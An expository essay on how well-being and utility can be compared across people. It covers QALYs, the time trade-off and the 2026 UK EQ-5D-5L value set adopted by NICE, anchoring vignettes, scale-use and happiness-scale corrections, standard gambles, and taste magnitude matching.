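Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make more sense than their critics allow. We can say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, and the fact that he can't choose either does not make it meaningless, since a sick person can prefer to be well without being able to bring it about. But they doubt that such preferences can support a theory on which well-being consists in getting what one prefers. They argue that any version has at least one of three faults:

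- it sometimes ranks a person's own possible lives differently from how she ranks them herself;
- it leaves a huge number of comparisons between people undecided;
- it makes what is good for people depend on preferences in an oddly holistic and ungrounded way.

The two spectators show how the second fault can arise. If a comparison holds only when all spectators agree, their disagreement leaves the choice between X and Y undecided. Letting a majority decide gives a definite answer, but that rule has to be justified.

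This method involves more discovery than the zero–one rule, because a survey could find out what spectators prefer. The survey would measure their opinions of Ana's and Ben's lives. Those opinions are evidence about how the lives compare if the spectators are good judges, but nobody can check whether they are without another way to compare the lives. The problem of transformative experience applies here too, because a childless spectator who imagines being Ana does not know what being a parent is like.

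### Are there any facts to discover?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued that science cannot settle comparisons of utility between people. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he recalled a story in which an official explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but he saw no way to prove him wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical principle rather than a scientific finding.

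According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that if utility represents strength of preference, the zero–one rule is the only way to compare it. They reply that their other rules are counterexamples. That refutes him if any consistent rule counts as a comparison, but Hausman could ask why we should think that people with equal variances have equally strong preferences.

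Greaves and Lederman suggest that preferences are hard to compare between people because each person's preferences form a separate ranking, and nothing obvious connects one ranking with another. A hedonist, who thinks well-being consists in pleasure, can compare people by the similarity of their brain states. Villiger's realist reading of utilities allows for a similar comparison, since researchers might one day find that similar states in two brains go with similar strengths of preference.

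In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2003), the philosopher Christian List compares the problem to translating an unknown language. W. V. Quine argued that different translations could equally well fit everything the speakers say and do. List argues that the evidence cannot settle comparisons of utility either, even on generous assumptions about what counts as evidence. If there is also no fact beyond the evidence that settles them, the comparisons are indeterminate. He describes two non-arbitrary ways to settle them. One is to give certain states a special ethical status, for example by deciding that everyone at a basic level of nutrition and shelter counts as equally well off. The other is to assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable, such as a facial expression or a physiological response.

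The second of these is close to how people already compare pain. A nurse who sees two patients with the same burn, grimace and racing pulse assumes that they suffer about equally. She can't prove it, but otherwise she would have to suppose that two similar bodies in similar conditions produce very different feelings for no reason. This seems a better basis for an anchor than any of the statistical rules, though it is most convincing for simple sensations, since parents' faces, for example, reveal much less about how much they value parenthood.

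### Deciding without a common unit

Some decisions don't require comparing utilities between people. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people who have to agree on an outcome. In his solution, each person's gain from an agreement is how much better they do than if the two fail to agree, and the best agreement is the one with the largest product of the two gains.

If W is what happens without an agreement, X has a product of 10 × 1 = 10 and Y has a product of 0 × 10 = 0, so X wins. Nash also allowed people to agree on a gamble, which this example leaves out. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten changes the products to 100 and 0, and multiplying them by any other positive number would also leave X ahead. Adding a constant to his utilities doesn't change the products, because subtracting the value of W cancels it.

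However, the result depends heavily on the value of the outcome without an agreement. If that outcome were worth −10 to Ana instead of 0, the products would be 20 × 1 = 20 for X and 10 × 10 = 100 for Y, and Y would win. Ana would lose out because she had more to fear from a failure to agree. The products don't measure who gains more, so bargaining can settle a dispute between Ana and Ben but can't convert either person's utilities to the other's scale.

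### Treating future selves like other people

A prospective parent may need to make this kind of comparison between her own life before and after having a child. In *Transformative Experience and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2015), the philosopher R. A. Briggs argues that theories that define well-being as satisfied preferences make it hard to compare one person's well-being before and after a transformative experience, just as they make it hard to compare the well-being of two people. Briggs surveys possible solutions and notes subtle differences between the two problems.

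In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew writes that he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and came to think of himself in such cases as a collective of selves with different values. He combines their utilities in a weighted sum, which requires at least a common unit. The zero–one rule would supply one, but if the only options were adopting and not adopting, it would make both selves' preferences the same size, so a faint reluctance now would count as much as a parent's intense attachment to a child.

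Bargaining between the selves is no easier, since the parent exists only if the person adopts, and it is unclear what her position would be without an agreement. But a parent can remember some of her earlier life, whereas neither Ana nor Ben can remember the other's. She can compare a quiet evening now with one before she became a parent. Her memory may be unreliable, and she cannot consult it before she chooses, but it gives her some evidence about whether a quiet evening is worth less to her than it used to be. The zero–one rule would assume how two people's utilities compare without evidence of this kind.

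## Death and full health as anchors in health economics

Health services have to compare benefits to different people. The same money could pay for a drug that lets cancer patients live a few months longer or one that clears other patients' skin. Health economists compare these benefits on a scale with the same two anchors for everyone, where being dead has a utility of 0 and full health has a utility of 1. Public bodies have used these anchors for decades to decide which treatments to fund.

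### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year in full health or anything that counts as equally good. To count a patient's QALYs, economists multiply the time she spends in each state of health by its utility and add up the products:

QALYs = sum over health states of (utility × years in that state)

Ten years at 0.7 are worth 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. A treatment that raises a patient from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years adds 2 QALYs, and so does one that gives someone two more years in full health.

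The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises treatments for the health service in England. It divides a new treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides. If the treatment costs £20,000 more than the existing one and adds 0.8 QALYs, each extra QALY costs £25,000. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

### Trading years for health

The utilities in the UK come from the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years in a certain state of health and then dying, and offers her a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, then

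10 × u = 7 × 1

and the state has a utility of 0.7. The method resembles the standard gamble, except that she gives up years instead of accepting a risk.

The calculation assumes that she cares equally about every year. If each year matters 5% less to her than the one before, the same answer implies a utility of about 0.75, because the three years she gave up were the ones she cared about least. Answers can also reflect things other than health. A father of young children might refuse to give up even a month because they need him, and the method would then give even a painful illness a utility of 1.

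### States worse than being dead

Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years bedridden and in extreme pain. For them the state has a utility below 0, and no length of healthy life is short enough to match it. The usual method today, called the composite time trade-off, handles this by adding ten years in full health before the ten bad years. Suppose someone finds this twenty-year life only as good as six years in full health. Then

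10 × 1 + 10 × u = 6

and u is −0.4. In effect, the ten bad years cancel four good ones. They can cancel at most ten, so the lowest value the method can record is −1. According to *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025), researchers generally treat 1 as a true upper limit, because nothing counts as better than full health, but regard the lowest value as a product of the method. A person who answers −1 might really put the state at −3. The paper also raises the possibility that people have no well-defined utilities for very poor health, because it is so hard to imagine.

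The British study that produced the previous UK values, in the 1990s, handled these states differently. It asked people to compare dying immediately with a ten-year life that began in the bad state and ended in full health. If someone thought that three months in the state followed by 9.75 healthy years was no better than dying immediately, then

0.25 × u + 9.75 × 1 = 0

and u is −39. In an average, that one answer would cancel the answers of 39 people who thought the state as good as full health. The researchers therefore squeezed all negative values into the range from 0 to −1, which turned −39 into −0.975 and −4 into −0.8. This kept the states in the same order, but the new numbers were no longer the utilities that people's answers implied. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, note that using different procedures above and below 0 raised concerns about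 whether the values on either side were comparable.

### From 102 states to 3,125

Most of the health states that NICE needs to value come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about patients' mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five answers to each question, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 states. Each state has a five-digit code, such as 11111 for full health and 55555 for the worst state. A value set is a table that gives every code a utility.

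*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest value set, based on interviews with 1,200 adults from the four nations of the UK in 2023, mostly by video. The sample was representative for age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Each person valued ten states by time trade-off and could mark answers for reconsideration, and the researchers excluded the marked answers. Participants valued 102 states in all, about 3% of those the EQ-5D-5L can describe.

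Researchers choose such states to cover the range of severity. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population*, a study that followed the international design, each person valued eight states from a pool of 80, plus the worst state and one very mild state.

A statistical model supplies the other values. It subtracts an amount from 1 for each problem:

utility = 1 − (sum of the amounts for the five answers)

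"No problems" subtracts nothing, so each question needs four amounts, 20 in all. Suppose slight problems with walking subtract 0.05, slight problems with usual activities 0.04 and moderate pain 0.08 (the figures are invented). State 21231 has these three problems, so its utility is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, even if no participant valued it. The researchers choose the amounts that best fit participants' answers. For the UK they used a random-effects Tobit model, which allows for people who give generally high or low values and can treat an answer of −1 as meaning "−1 or lower".

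This is supervised learning with utilities as labels. The inputs are five digits, the label is a person's answer to the time trade-off, and the model predicts values for about 3,000 states that nobody in the study valued. This is possible because every participant uses the same two anchors, the questionnaire reduces health to five answers, and the researchers can pay for as many labels as they need. The states also share parts, such as moderate pain, that participants have already valued in other combinations, so the model only has to put familiar problems together in a new way. Parenthood does not divide as neatly into parts that childless people have already valued.

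Combining the parts still requires an assumption about how they interact, since extreme pain might matter less to someone who already can't get out of bed. Cheng and colleagues mention recent criticism that researchers have not adequately justified or tested such assumptions.

### How much people disagree

The value set predicts an average. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (2026) points out that conventional methods never produce a complete set of utilities for any individual, because each participant values only a few states.

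In a newer method, researchers ask each person enough questions about the five dimensions and death to construct a value set for that person alone. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* did this for 874 people, who were not a representative sample, and found that their preferences varied greatly. The personal value sets correctly predicted 78% of their choices between pairs of states that the researchers had held back. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so many predictions were still wrong even though they were based on each person's own answers.

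People differ most clearly about death. *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* used the same method with about 60 people and found marked differences in how they rated full health, death and the worst state. The results suggested two groups with different attitudes to death, though the sample was too small to establish this. When researchers interviewed 76 people in 2015 for an earlier version of the method, almost a quarter said no state in the EQ-5D was worse than being dead.

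These differences limit what a patient can learn from the table. Her own scale also includes death and full health, so she can read 0.7 as a prediction that she would give up three years out of ten to avoid the state, and test it by asking herself whether she would. But if she is among the quarter who think no state is worse than death, any negative value is wrong for her.

Patients and the public may also value the same health state differently. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance reported that dialysis patients gave life on dialysis a higher utility than members of the public did. Later evidence on whether this holds generally is mixed. One meta-analysis found no significant difference between the two groups, while another found that patients gave somewhat higher values. Patients may rate their condition higher because they have adapted to it, or because healthy people think only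 about what they would lose by being ill.

NICE requires values from the general public, who pay for the health service and may one day need it. Many of these people have never experienced the health states they value, and an illness severe enough to change someone's life is a transformative experience in Paul's sense. The labels therefore record what people expect a health state to be worth. A model could predict these labels perfectly and still be wrong about what life with the illness is worth to people who have it.

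### What a new value set changes

Researchers can apply different value sets to the same patients' answers and compare the results. Cheng and colleagues did this with questionnaires from 7,169 people in a 2017 health survey. They compared the new UK value set with the one for England from *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018). NICE had declined to use the England set after reviewers raised concerns about its data and modelling.

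| | New UK set | England set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible value | −0.567 | −0.285 |
| Average, all respondents | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Average, those in very bad health by their own account | 0.243 | 0.313 |

The two sets give almost identical overall averages because most people have few health problems. For people in very bad health, a year of full health would add 0.757 QALYs on the UK set and 0.687 on the England set, a gap of 0.07, or about 10%. Cheng and colleagues trace this gap mainly to pain, and stress that it does not show which set is more accurate, since there is no external standard to check them against.

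The older UK set, for the three-answer version of the questionnaire, has a lowest value of −0.594, close to the new one. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary by the health economics research organisation OHE, explains that utilities above this minimum are now higher on average and closer together, especially for mild and moderate problems. This favours treatments that extend life. If the utility of a state rises from 0.6 to 0.7, an extra year of life in that state adds 0.7 QALYs instead of 0.6, but curing someone of it for a year adds only 0.3 instead of 0.4.

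Researchers at the University of Sheffield recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new set. The QALYs gained from cancer treatments rose by 12.5% on average, according to *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), an announcement by ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. For non-cancer treatments that improve quality of life without extending it, they fell by 37.5%. A fall of that size would cut the 0.8 QALYs in the earlier example to 0.5 and raise the cost per QALY from £25,000 to £40,000, above NICE's threshold, even though the treatment would work just as well. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) lists migraine, ulcerative colitis and plaque psoriasis among the conditions whose treatments became less cost-effective.

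NICE adopted the new set anyway on 27 August 2026, arguing that the old one relied on weaker methods and on opinions from the early 1990s. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has an obvious interest, but its analysis of 71 appraisals found the same general pattern as the Sheffield study.

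### Counting everyone's full health equally

Economists treat the distance from death to full health as equal for everyone so that they can average different people's answers or add up QALYs for different patients. The time trade-off cannot test this assumption. If being alive and well were worth twice as much to Ana as to Ben, both might still give up three years out of ten to avoid an illness, and the illness would be scored 0.7 for both.

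The assumption is hard to believe as a claim about how much people value their lives. Someone who wakes up delighted every morning probably has more to lose by dying than someone who has been tired of life for years. Torrance, who helped develop the time trade-off, defended the assumption in 1986 because it makes the method egalitarian within health. A health service that follows it won't spend more on saving cheerful people than on saving gloomy ones. This is one of the ways List suggested of settling comparisons between people, by giving certain states a special ethical status. The assumption is then an ethical rule rather than a measurement, so finding that Ana values her life more than Ben values his would not refute it.

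Even as a rule of fairness, giving full health the same value for everyone has awkward results. A person with a permanent disability cannot reach full health. If their health is valued at 0.6, an extra year of life gains them 0.6 QALYs, while someone in full health gains 1.

People who consider some states far worse than death also have more influence on the value set. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Michał Jakubczyk, *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, whose subtitle names an alternative, anchoring on the largest health gains. One way would be to apply the zero–one rule to health alone, setting each person's worst state of health to 0. Suppose Ana and Ben can have only two problems, extreme pain and extreme depression. If they have both, Ana's utility is 0.5 and Ben's is −1.

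| Utility lost | Ana | Ben | Average | Average with each person's worst state at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme pain | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Extreme depression | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.475 |

Depression is the worse problem if death is set at 0, but pain is worse if the worst state is set at 0. Ben would give up more of his life than Ana would to avoid these problems, and people can reasonably disagree about whether his preferences should therefore count for more in deciding which problem is worse.

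In the time trade-off, people are asked only about their own lives, so their answers don't show whether the public considers the anchors fair. OHE reports that when researchers ask how the health service should treat patients near the end of life, many people prefer improving those patients' quality of life to extending it. The new value set tends to favour extending life. NICE also departs from strict equality when it multiplies the QALYs gained by people with very severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. These multipliers suggest that even NICE, the main user of the anchors, does not think they settle what a fair comparison is.

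### Language models and health values

A language model might estimate such values more cheaply than 1,200 interviews. In the experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose between pairs of life stories that varied in income, longevity and working conditions. Its choices implied values for several features of a life that were similar to those implied by people's choices. This is encouraging evidence about some of the trade-offs involved, but it does not show that the model can place an illness between death and full health.

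*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested how well GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. The 50 patients were synthetic, with answers generated from those of real patients. Because the labels were choices, the experiment measured errors in predicting choices, not utilities.

To measure a model's error in valuing health, researchers could describe each of the 102 states to it, ask for a time trade-off and compare its answers with the participants' averages. The two value sets in Cheng and colleagues' comparison offer a rough standard. They differ by 0.02 for the average respondent, so a model with errors of that size on typical patients would disagree with the UK set about as much as the England set does. Researchers would need to report errors for severe states separately,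 because the average error could be small even if those errors were large. They would also have to use values that were unpublished when the model was trained, since a model trained on the published values could reproduce them without being able to value new states.

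## Anchors for ratings of happiness and sensation

Health economists can pay a thousand people to say how many years of life they would give up to avoid an illness. Surveys about life in general usually ask for a rating instead, such as life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and many parents have answered them. Villiger finds ratings easier to interpret and more feasible to collect than utilities, although he doubts that the steps between ratings are equal, that people understand the words in the same way, and that value is only a matter of liking.

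Unequal steps matter when a choice involves risk. Suppose a woman rates her present life 5 out of 7, and a system predicts that as a parent she would rate it 7 or 3, with equal chances. If the steps are equal, having a child and staying childless have the same expected value. If she would lose more by falling from 5 to 3 than she would gain by rising from 5 to 7, staying childless is the better choice.

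His doubt about words is part of a wider problem with scale use, the way a person turns a feeling or judgement into a point on a rating scale. Two equally happy people may tick 6 and 8 because one grew up in a family that disapproved of boasting. Researchers have tried to correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same things.

### Rating fictional people

When people report whether they voted, researchers can check their answers against public records. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, calls such records external anchors. There are no records of how much say citizens feel they have in government, so King, Murray and colleagues proposed asking people to rate fictional characters as well as themselves, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). One character has no clean drinking water, cannot vote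 and believes that nobody in government cares.

The simplest correction replaces a person's rating of herself with her position among the characters. Suppose two people both rate their own political influence 3 out of 5. The first gives the man without water a 1, so she considers herself more influential than he is. The second gives him a 3, so she thinks she has no more influence than he does. The correction therefore ranks the first person higher. King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that needs character ratings from only some of the respondents, which makes the method cheaper.

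In a well-known example of anchoring vignettes, people in China rated their political influence higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, but correcting the ratings with the vignettes reversed the order. According to *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a post on a Harvard blog, Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as influence. The corrected order is easier to believe because Mexican voters had removed a party from power in 2000 after seven decades.

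The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for the characters as for themselves. Vignette equivalence means that everyone reads a description as showing the same level of whatever they are rating, apart from random error. Grol-Prokopczyk et al. (2015) tested both assumptions on widely used descriptions of people's health. The results were encouraging for response consistency, but people from different countries and social classes seemed to read the same description as showing different levels of health.

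The economist Angus Deaton has raised the related objection that a short description leaves out most of a life, and readers may fill the gaps with details from their own. Readers may also differ in how well they can imagine a life unlike theirs. A description of a tired father with two small children would probably fail for both reasons. Parents would remember things the text leaves out, and childless readers, if Paul is right, couldn't know what the father's life is like.

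### Rating circles and lines

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate how dark several grey circles were, from 0 for the lowest level possible to 100 for the highest. People also rated how curvy some lines were and how large a region was on a map of a fictional continent. The researchers call these calibration questions because the right answer should be the same for everyone, so differences in ratings must come from how people use the scale or from error. Nine of the 18 calibration questions were visual and nine described situations, such as having a good or a bad memory. The main results come from 3,358 Americans who were recruited online and passed quality checks.

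They found that one person's answers were roughly a straight-line function of another's. Each person's scale use therefore comes down to two numbers. A "shifter" raises or lowers all her ratings, and a "stretcher" spreads them out or squeezes them together around a point near 60:

her rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (average rating − 60)

The average rating here is what people in general would give the same circle or state of well-being. Two hypothetical respondents, Eve and Finn, illustrate the effect.

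| Average rating | Eve (shifter 8, stretcher 1.3) | Finn (shifter 0, stretcher 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 54 |
| 80 | 94 | 72 |

Their ratings of a mediocre life are almost the same, but their ratings of a very good one differ by 22 points. Neither rater is unusual, since Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the shifter has a standard deviation of about 8 points and that 95% of stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6.

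The formula has a slope and an intercept, like the one that translated Ana's utilities to Ben's scale, and the calibration questions serve as anchors. But this works for happiness only if people, on average, use the scale the same way for their own well-being as for circles and fictional situations. The evidence for that is mixed. People who gave high ratings on the visual questions also tended to rate their own lives highly, but the correlation was only 0.12. It was 0.39 for the described situations, perhaps because people use scales more similarly for related subjects, or because they filled gaps in the descriptions with details from their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues compared different kinds of calibration question and estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all of them. A correction based on circles would therefore miss much of the scale use that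 is specific to happiness.

One test of the correction used height and weight, which people can measure. Respondents rated their height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. If the ratings reflected only height, the standardised slope between the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after it. For weight, the slope rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of these large improvements probably comes from removing random error rather than differences in scale use. The procedure divides the corrected ratings by an estimate of their spread without random error, which is smaller than their full spread and so makes the slope steeper.

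The correction changes only some findings. Groups that used the scale differently still gave similar ratings near 70, which is about the average for life satisfaction, so the links between life satisfaction and income, marriage or religion hardly changed. The groups differed more near 55, the average for freedom from anxiety, and several results about freedom from anxiety changed. In a review for The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, the economist Caspar Kaiser called the work a major methodological innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

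The correction is much less useful for an individual. The estimated stretchers have an average standard error of 0.27. If Finn's estimate were off by that much, it would be 0.33 or 0.87 instead of 0.6. His rating of 72 would then correspond to an average rating of 96 or 74, so it could describe an almost perfect life or merely a good one. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct only statistics for groups, such as averages and correlations. A person's age, income and other recorded characteristics don't help much, because they explain only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% of the variation in stretchers. Someone who wanted an AI system to predict her own rating of parenthood would have to answer many more than 18 calibration questions, or rate many familiar experiences so that the system could learn how she uses the scale.

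A shifter and a stretcher also can't describe how everyone uses a scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studies people who use only a few prominent points, such as 0, 5 and 10. Less educated people do this more often, and ignoring it makes education seem to contribute little to life satisfaction, or even reduce it, once income is taken into account. Such a person's 5 could stand for anything from 3 to 7, and a linear adjustment can't recover which value they meant.

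### Can unequal steps reverse a finding?

Even if everyone used a scale in exactly the same way, its steps could be unequal. Suppose that in one town 60% of people say they are very happy and 40% not too happy, while everyone in another town says "pretty happy". If the three answers count as 3, 2 and 1, the first town averages 2.2 and the second 2. But if the middle answer is worth 2.6, the second town is happier. The first town's lead is

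0.6 × upper step − 0.4 × lower step

where the lower step runs from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" and the upper step from there to "very happy". The second town is ahead whenever the lower step is more than one and a half times the upper one.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem affects almost all comparisons of average happiness. They add that each answer covers a range of feelings, and the survey doesn't show how people are spread within it. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve. Suppose the curve for one town has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the curve for another has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.5. The first town is happier on average. But people would give the same answers if their real happiness were the exponential of these numbers, provided that the boundaries between the answers moved too.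 The averages are then

exp(1 + 1/2) ≈ 4.48 and exp(0.8 + 1.5/2) ≈ 4.71

so the second town is happier. When the variances differ, some transformation of this kind, or its mirror image, can always reverse the order.

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage and children on happiness. None followed from the survey answers without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. A system trained on such data could predict parents' answers, but its predictions would not show whether having children makes people happier on average.

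Some findings are immune to unequal steps. If the first town had a larger share of people above every boundary between answers, it would stay ahead however large each step was. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied to Bond and Lang by examining when reversals can occur and how plausible they are. Kaiser has since worked out how unequal the steps would have to be for each finding. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, calculate

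inequality of steps = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation

The result is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. In the example of the two towns, the order reverses once the lower step takes up more than 60% of the scale. Steps of 0.6 and 0.4 have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest possible standard deviation, for steps of 1 and 0, is 0.5. The order therefore reverses at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

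To find out what is realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in Britain and the United States to space sliders for the answers 0 to 10 along a line, according to how they had understood those answers when rating their own lives. Among the 883 who passed the checks, the average inequality was 0.174. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their height with their actual height, mostly gave somewhat lower figures. If these averages are about right, people treat the steps as only slightly unequal.

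They then recalculated more than 28,000 results from 73 published papers on well-being. About 60% could change sign if the steps between answers could be any size, but only about 25% could if the differences between steps had to be realistic. The 25% is a worst case, because it includes every result that some realistic spacing would reverse, whether or not people actually space the answers that way. Precisely estimated results were much less likely to be reversible. To check Bond and Lang's point about feelings within an answer, Kaiser and Lepinteur also compared ratings on an ordinary scale with ratings on a continuous one, and found almost identical results.

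The reply is reassuring about whether something makes people more satisfied, but less so about how much. Estimates of how much extra income would make up for losing a job varied widely under realistic spacings between ratings. Expected utility calculations need to compare the sizes of effects, because a choice under risk depends on the ratio between a possible gain and a possible loss. The woman who might rate parenthood 7 or 3 could not use these results to decide whether to become a parent, even if she trusted both the ratings and their probabilities.

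### From life satisfaction to utilities

Even equal steps in satisfaction might not be equal steps in utility. Someone might agree that going from 2 to 4 improves satisfaction as much as going from 8 to 10, yet take far greater risks for the first improvement. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) used the standard gamble to measure this.

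In one study, 300 people in the UK, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political party, read about five lives. These ranged from the life of someone with a job, relationships and hobbies they love to that of someone who is poor, lonely and too ill to work. Participants' median ratings of life satisfaction for the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants also chose between living one of the lives for certain and taking a medical gamble that would lead to either a better life or a worse one (or, in one case, death). Those who refused a gamble with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse result saw safer gambles, with the chance of the worse result as low as 1 in a million.

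If a person is indifferent between the certain life and the gamble when the chance of the worse result is p, the fall in utility from the certain life to the worse result is (1 − p)/p times the rise to the better life. The median ratio in each of the four gambles between neighbouring states was about 2.2, so a loss counted for a little more than twice as much as the gain. Starting from death and applying this ratio at every step gives a complete set of utilities for someone with the median answers. In the table, death is 0 and the best life is 1.

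| Life satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|
| Death | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 |

For this person, rising from 2 to 4 is worth about ten times as much as rising from 8 to 10. The true curve may be flatter, because people tend to give very small chances too much weight. When Cooper and colleagues allowed for this, using estimates from an earlier study, people appeared less cautious but the general pattern remained. Participants also varied widely, and only 53% made personal choices that fitted expected utility well by the usual standard.

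This method, combined with predicted ratings, could help a person use other people's reports. Suppose a system predicts that Ben's life satisfaction would be either 4 or 10 as a parent, and 8 if he stayed childless. If his utilities were those in the table, having a child would be better only if the chance of a 10 were above about 88%. Nobody would have to convert a parent's utility to Ben's scale. But the predicted ratings would have to mean what Ben means by 4, 8 and 10, and people may use these numbers differently. His attitude to risk might also change once he had a child.

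Gambles also partly address Villiger's worry that value includes more than liking. When someone decides whether to risk one life for a chance at another, she can consider anything she cares about, including duties and achievements that don't make her more satisfied. This works only if the gamble describes the lives themselves. If it offers "an 8 instead of a 6", as it did for some of Cooper's participants, a parent who values raising a child more than her own satisfaction can't express that preference.

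The study does not show how one person's utilities compare with another's. Each participant compared lives only with other lives she might have, so fixing death at 0 and the best life at 1 for everyone is a convention, as it is in health economics. When Cooper and colleagues combined the utilities of different participants, they instead scaled each participant's utilities to have equal variance, the rule that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend as giving everyone an equal say.

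The method of combining people's utilities also affects the results. Participants made some choices as a policymaker, not knowing whether they would be among the winners or the losers. Cooper and colleagues used these choices to calculate what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the UK's actual unequal distribution. This level was 6.53 when they averaged the rescaled utilities and 5.69 when they used the median utilities, compared with an actual UK average of 7.45.

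### Matching a taste to a sound

Psychologists who study the senses have tried to compare people's experiences, not just the ratings people give them. Some people find a chemical called PROP intensely bitter, while others can hardly taste it. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk called the most sensitive people supertasters. She argued that ordinary scales, with labels such as "weak" and "very strong", can hide or even reverse the differences between more and less sensitive tasters, because people interpret the labels by the tastes they know. Words like "strong" and "large" are relative to what they describe, which is why a large mouse is smaller than a small elephant.

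Suppose the strongest taste a supertaster knows has an intensity of 200, and the strongest taste a non-taster knows has an intensity of 100. Each rates a soup as a percentage of their own maximum.

| Soup's intensity for the non-taster | Soup's intensity for the supertaster | Non-taster's rating | Supertaster's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

In the first row, the soup tastes twice as strong to the supertaster, but both people give it the same rating. In the second row, it tastes one and a half times as strong to the supertaster, but the supertaster gives it the lower rating. Rating grey circles would not reveal the problem, because both people may use numbers the same way for everything else. Similarly, if the greatest happiness Ana can imagine is far more intense than the greatest Ben can imagine, they may both rate their lives 80 out of 100 without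 being equally happy.

Joseph Stevens and Lawrence Marks developed magnitude matching around 1980. The method adds a standard from another sense. People taste solutions and listen to tones in a mixed order, and rate the intensity of both on one scale. They have to give the same number to a taste and a tone that seem equally intense. Researchers then rescale each person's numbers so that the tone ratings agree across people, and compare the rescaled taste ratings.

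Suppose a tone has an intensity of 50 for both people in the second row. The non-taster rates the tone 50 and the soup 40, while the supertaster, who uses numbers half as large, rates the tone 25 and the soup 30. Doubling the supertaster's numbers makes the tone ratings equal and raises the soup to 60, which recovers the real difference. *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* (Bartoshuk et al., 2004) compared scales in this way. Matching to sound showed large differences between supertasters and others that conventional labels could obscure. The paper also examined a scale whose top is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, so that its labels depend less on taste.

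One standard is enough here because intensity has a natural zero, which serves as the second anchor. A tone too quiet to hear or a solution too weak to taste has an intensity of 0 for everyone. Utilities have no zero that everyone agrees on.

The method assumes that the tones sound equally loud to both groups, on average. A sound meter cannot establish this, because it measures the sound, not how loud it seems. The assumption is reasonable if hearing is unrelated to taste, but the two are sometimes linked. A nerve that carries taste from the front of the tongue passes through the middle ear, so repeated ear infections could damage both senses. Researchers can exclude people with poor hearing and repeat the experiment with the brightness of lights or the heaviness of weights. If all these standards give the same difference in taste, that result is unlikely to come from differences in how the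 groups perceive the standards, because those differences would have to match across all of them. However, if supertasters experienced everything more intensely, every standard would understate the difference in taste.

Chance differences in hearing largely cancel out when researchers compare large groups, but not when they compare individuals. So a standard that works perfectly for groups could still translate poorly between Ana's ratings and Ben's.

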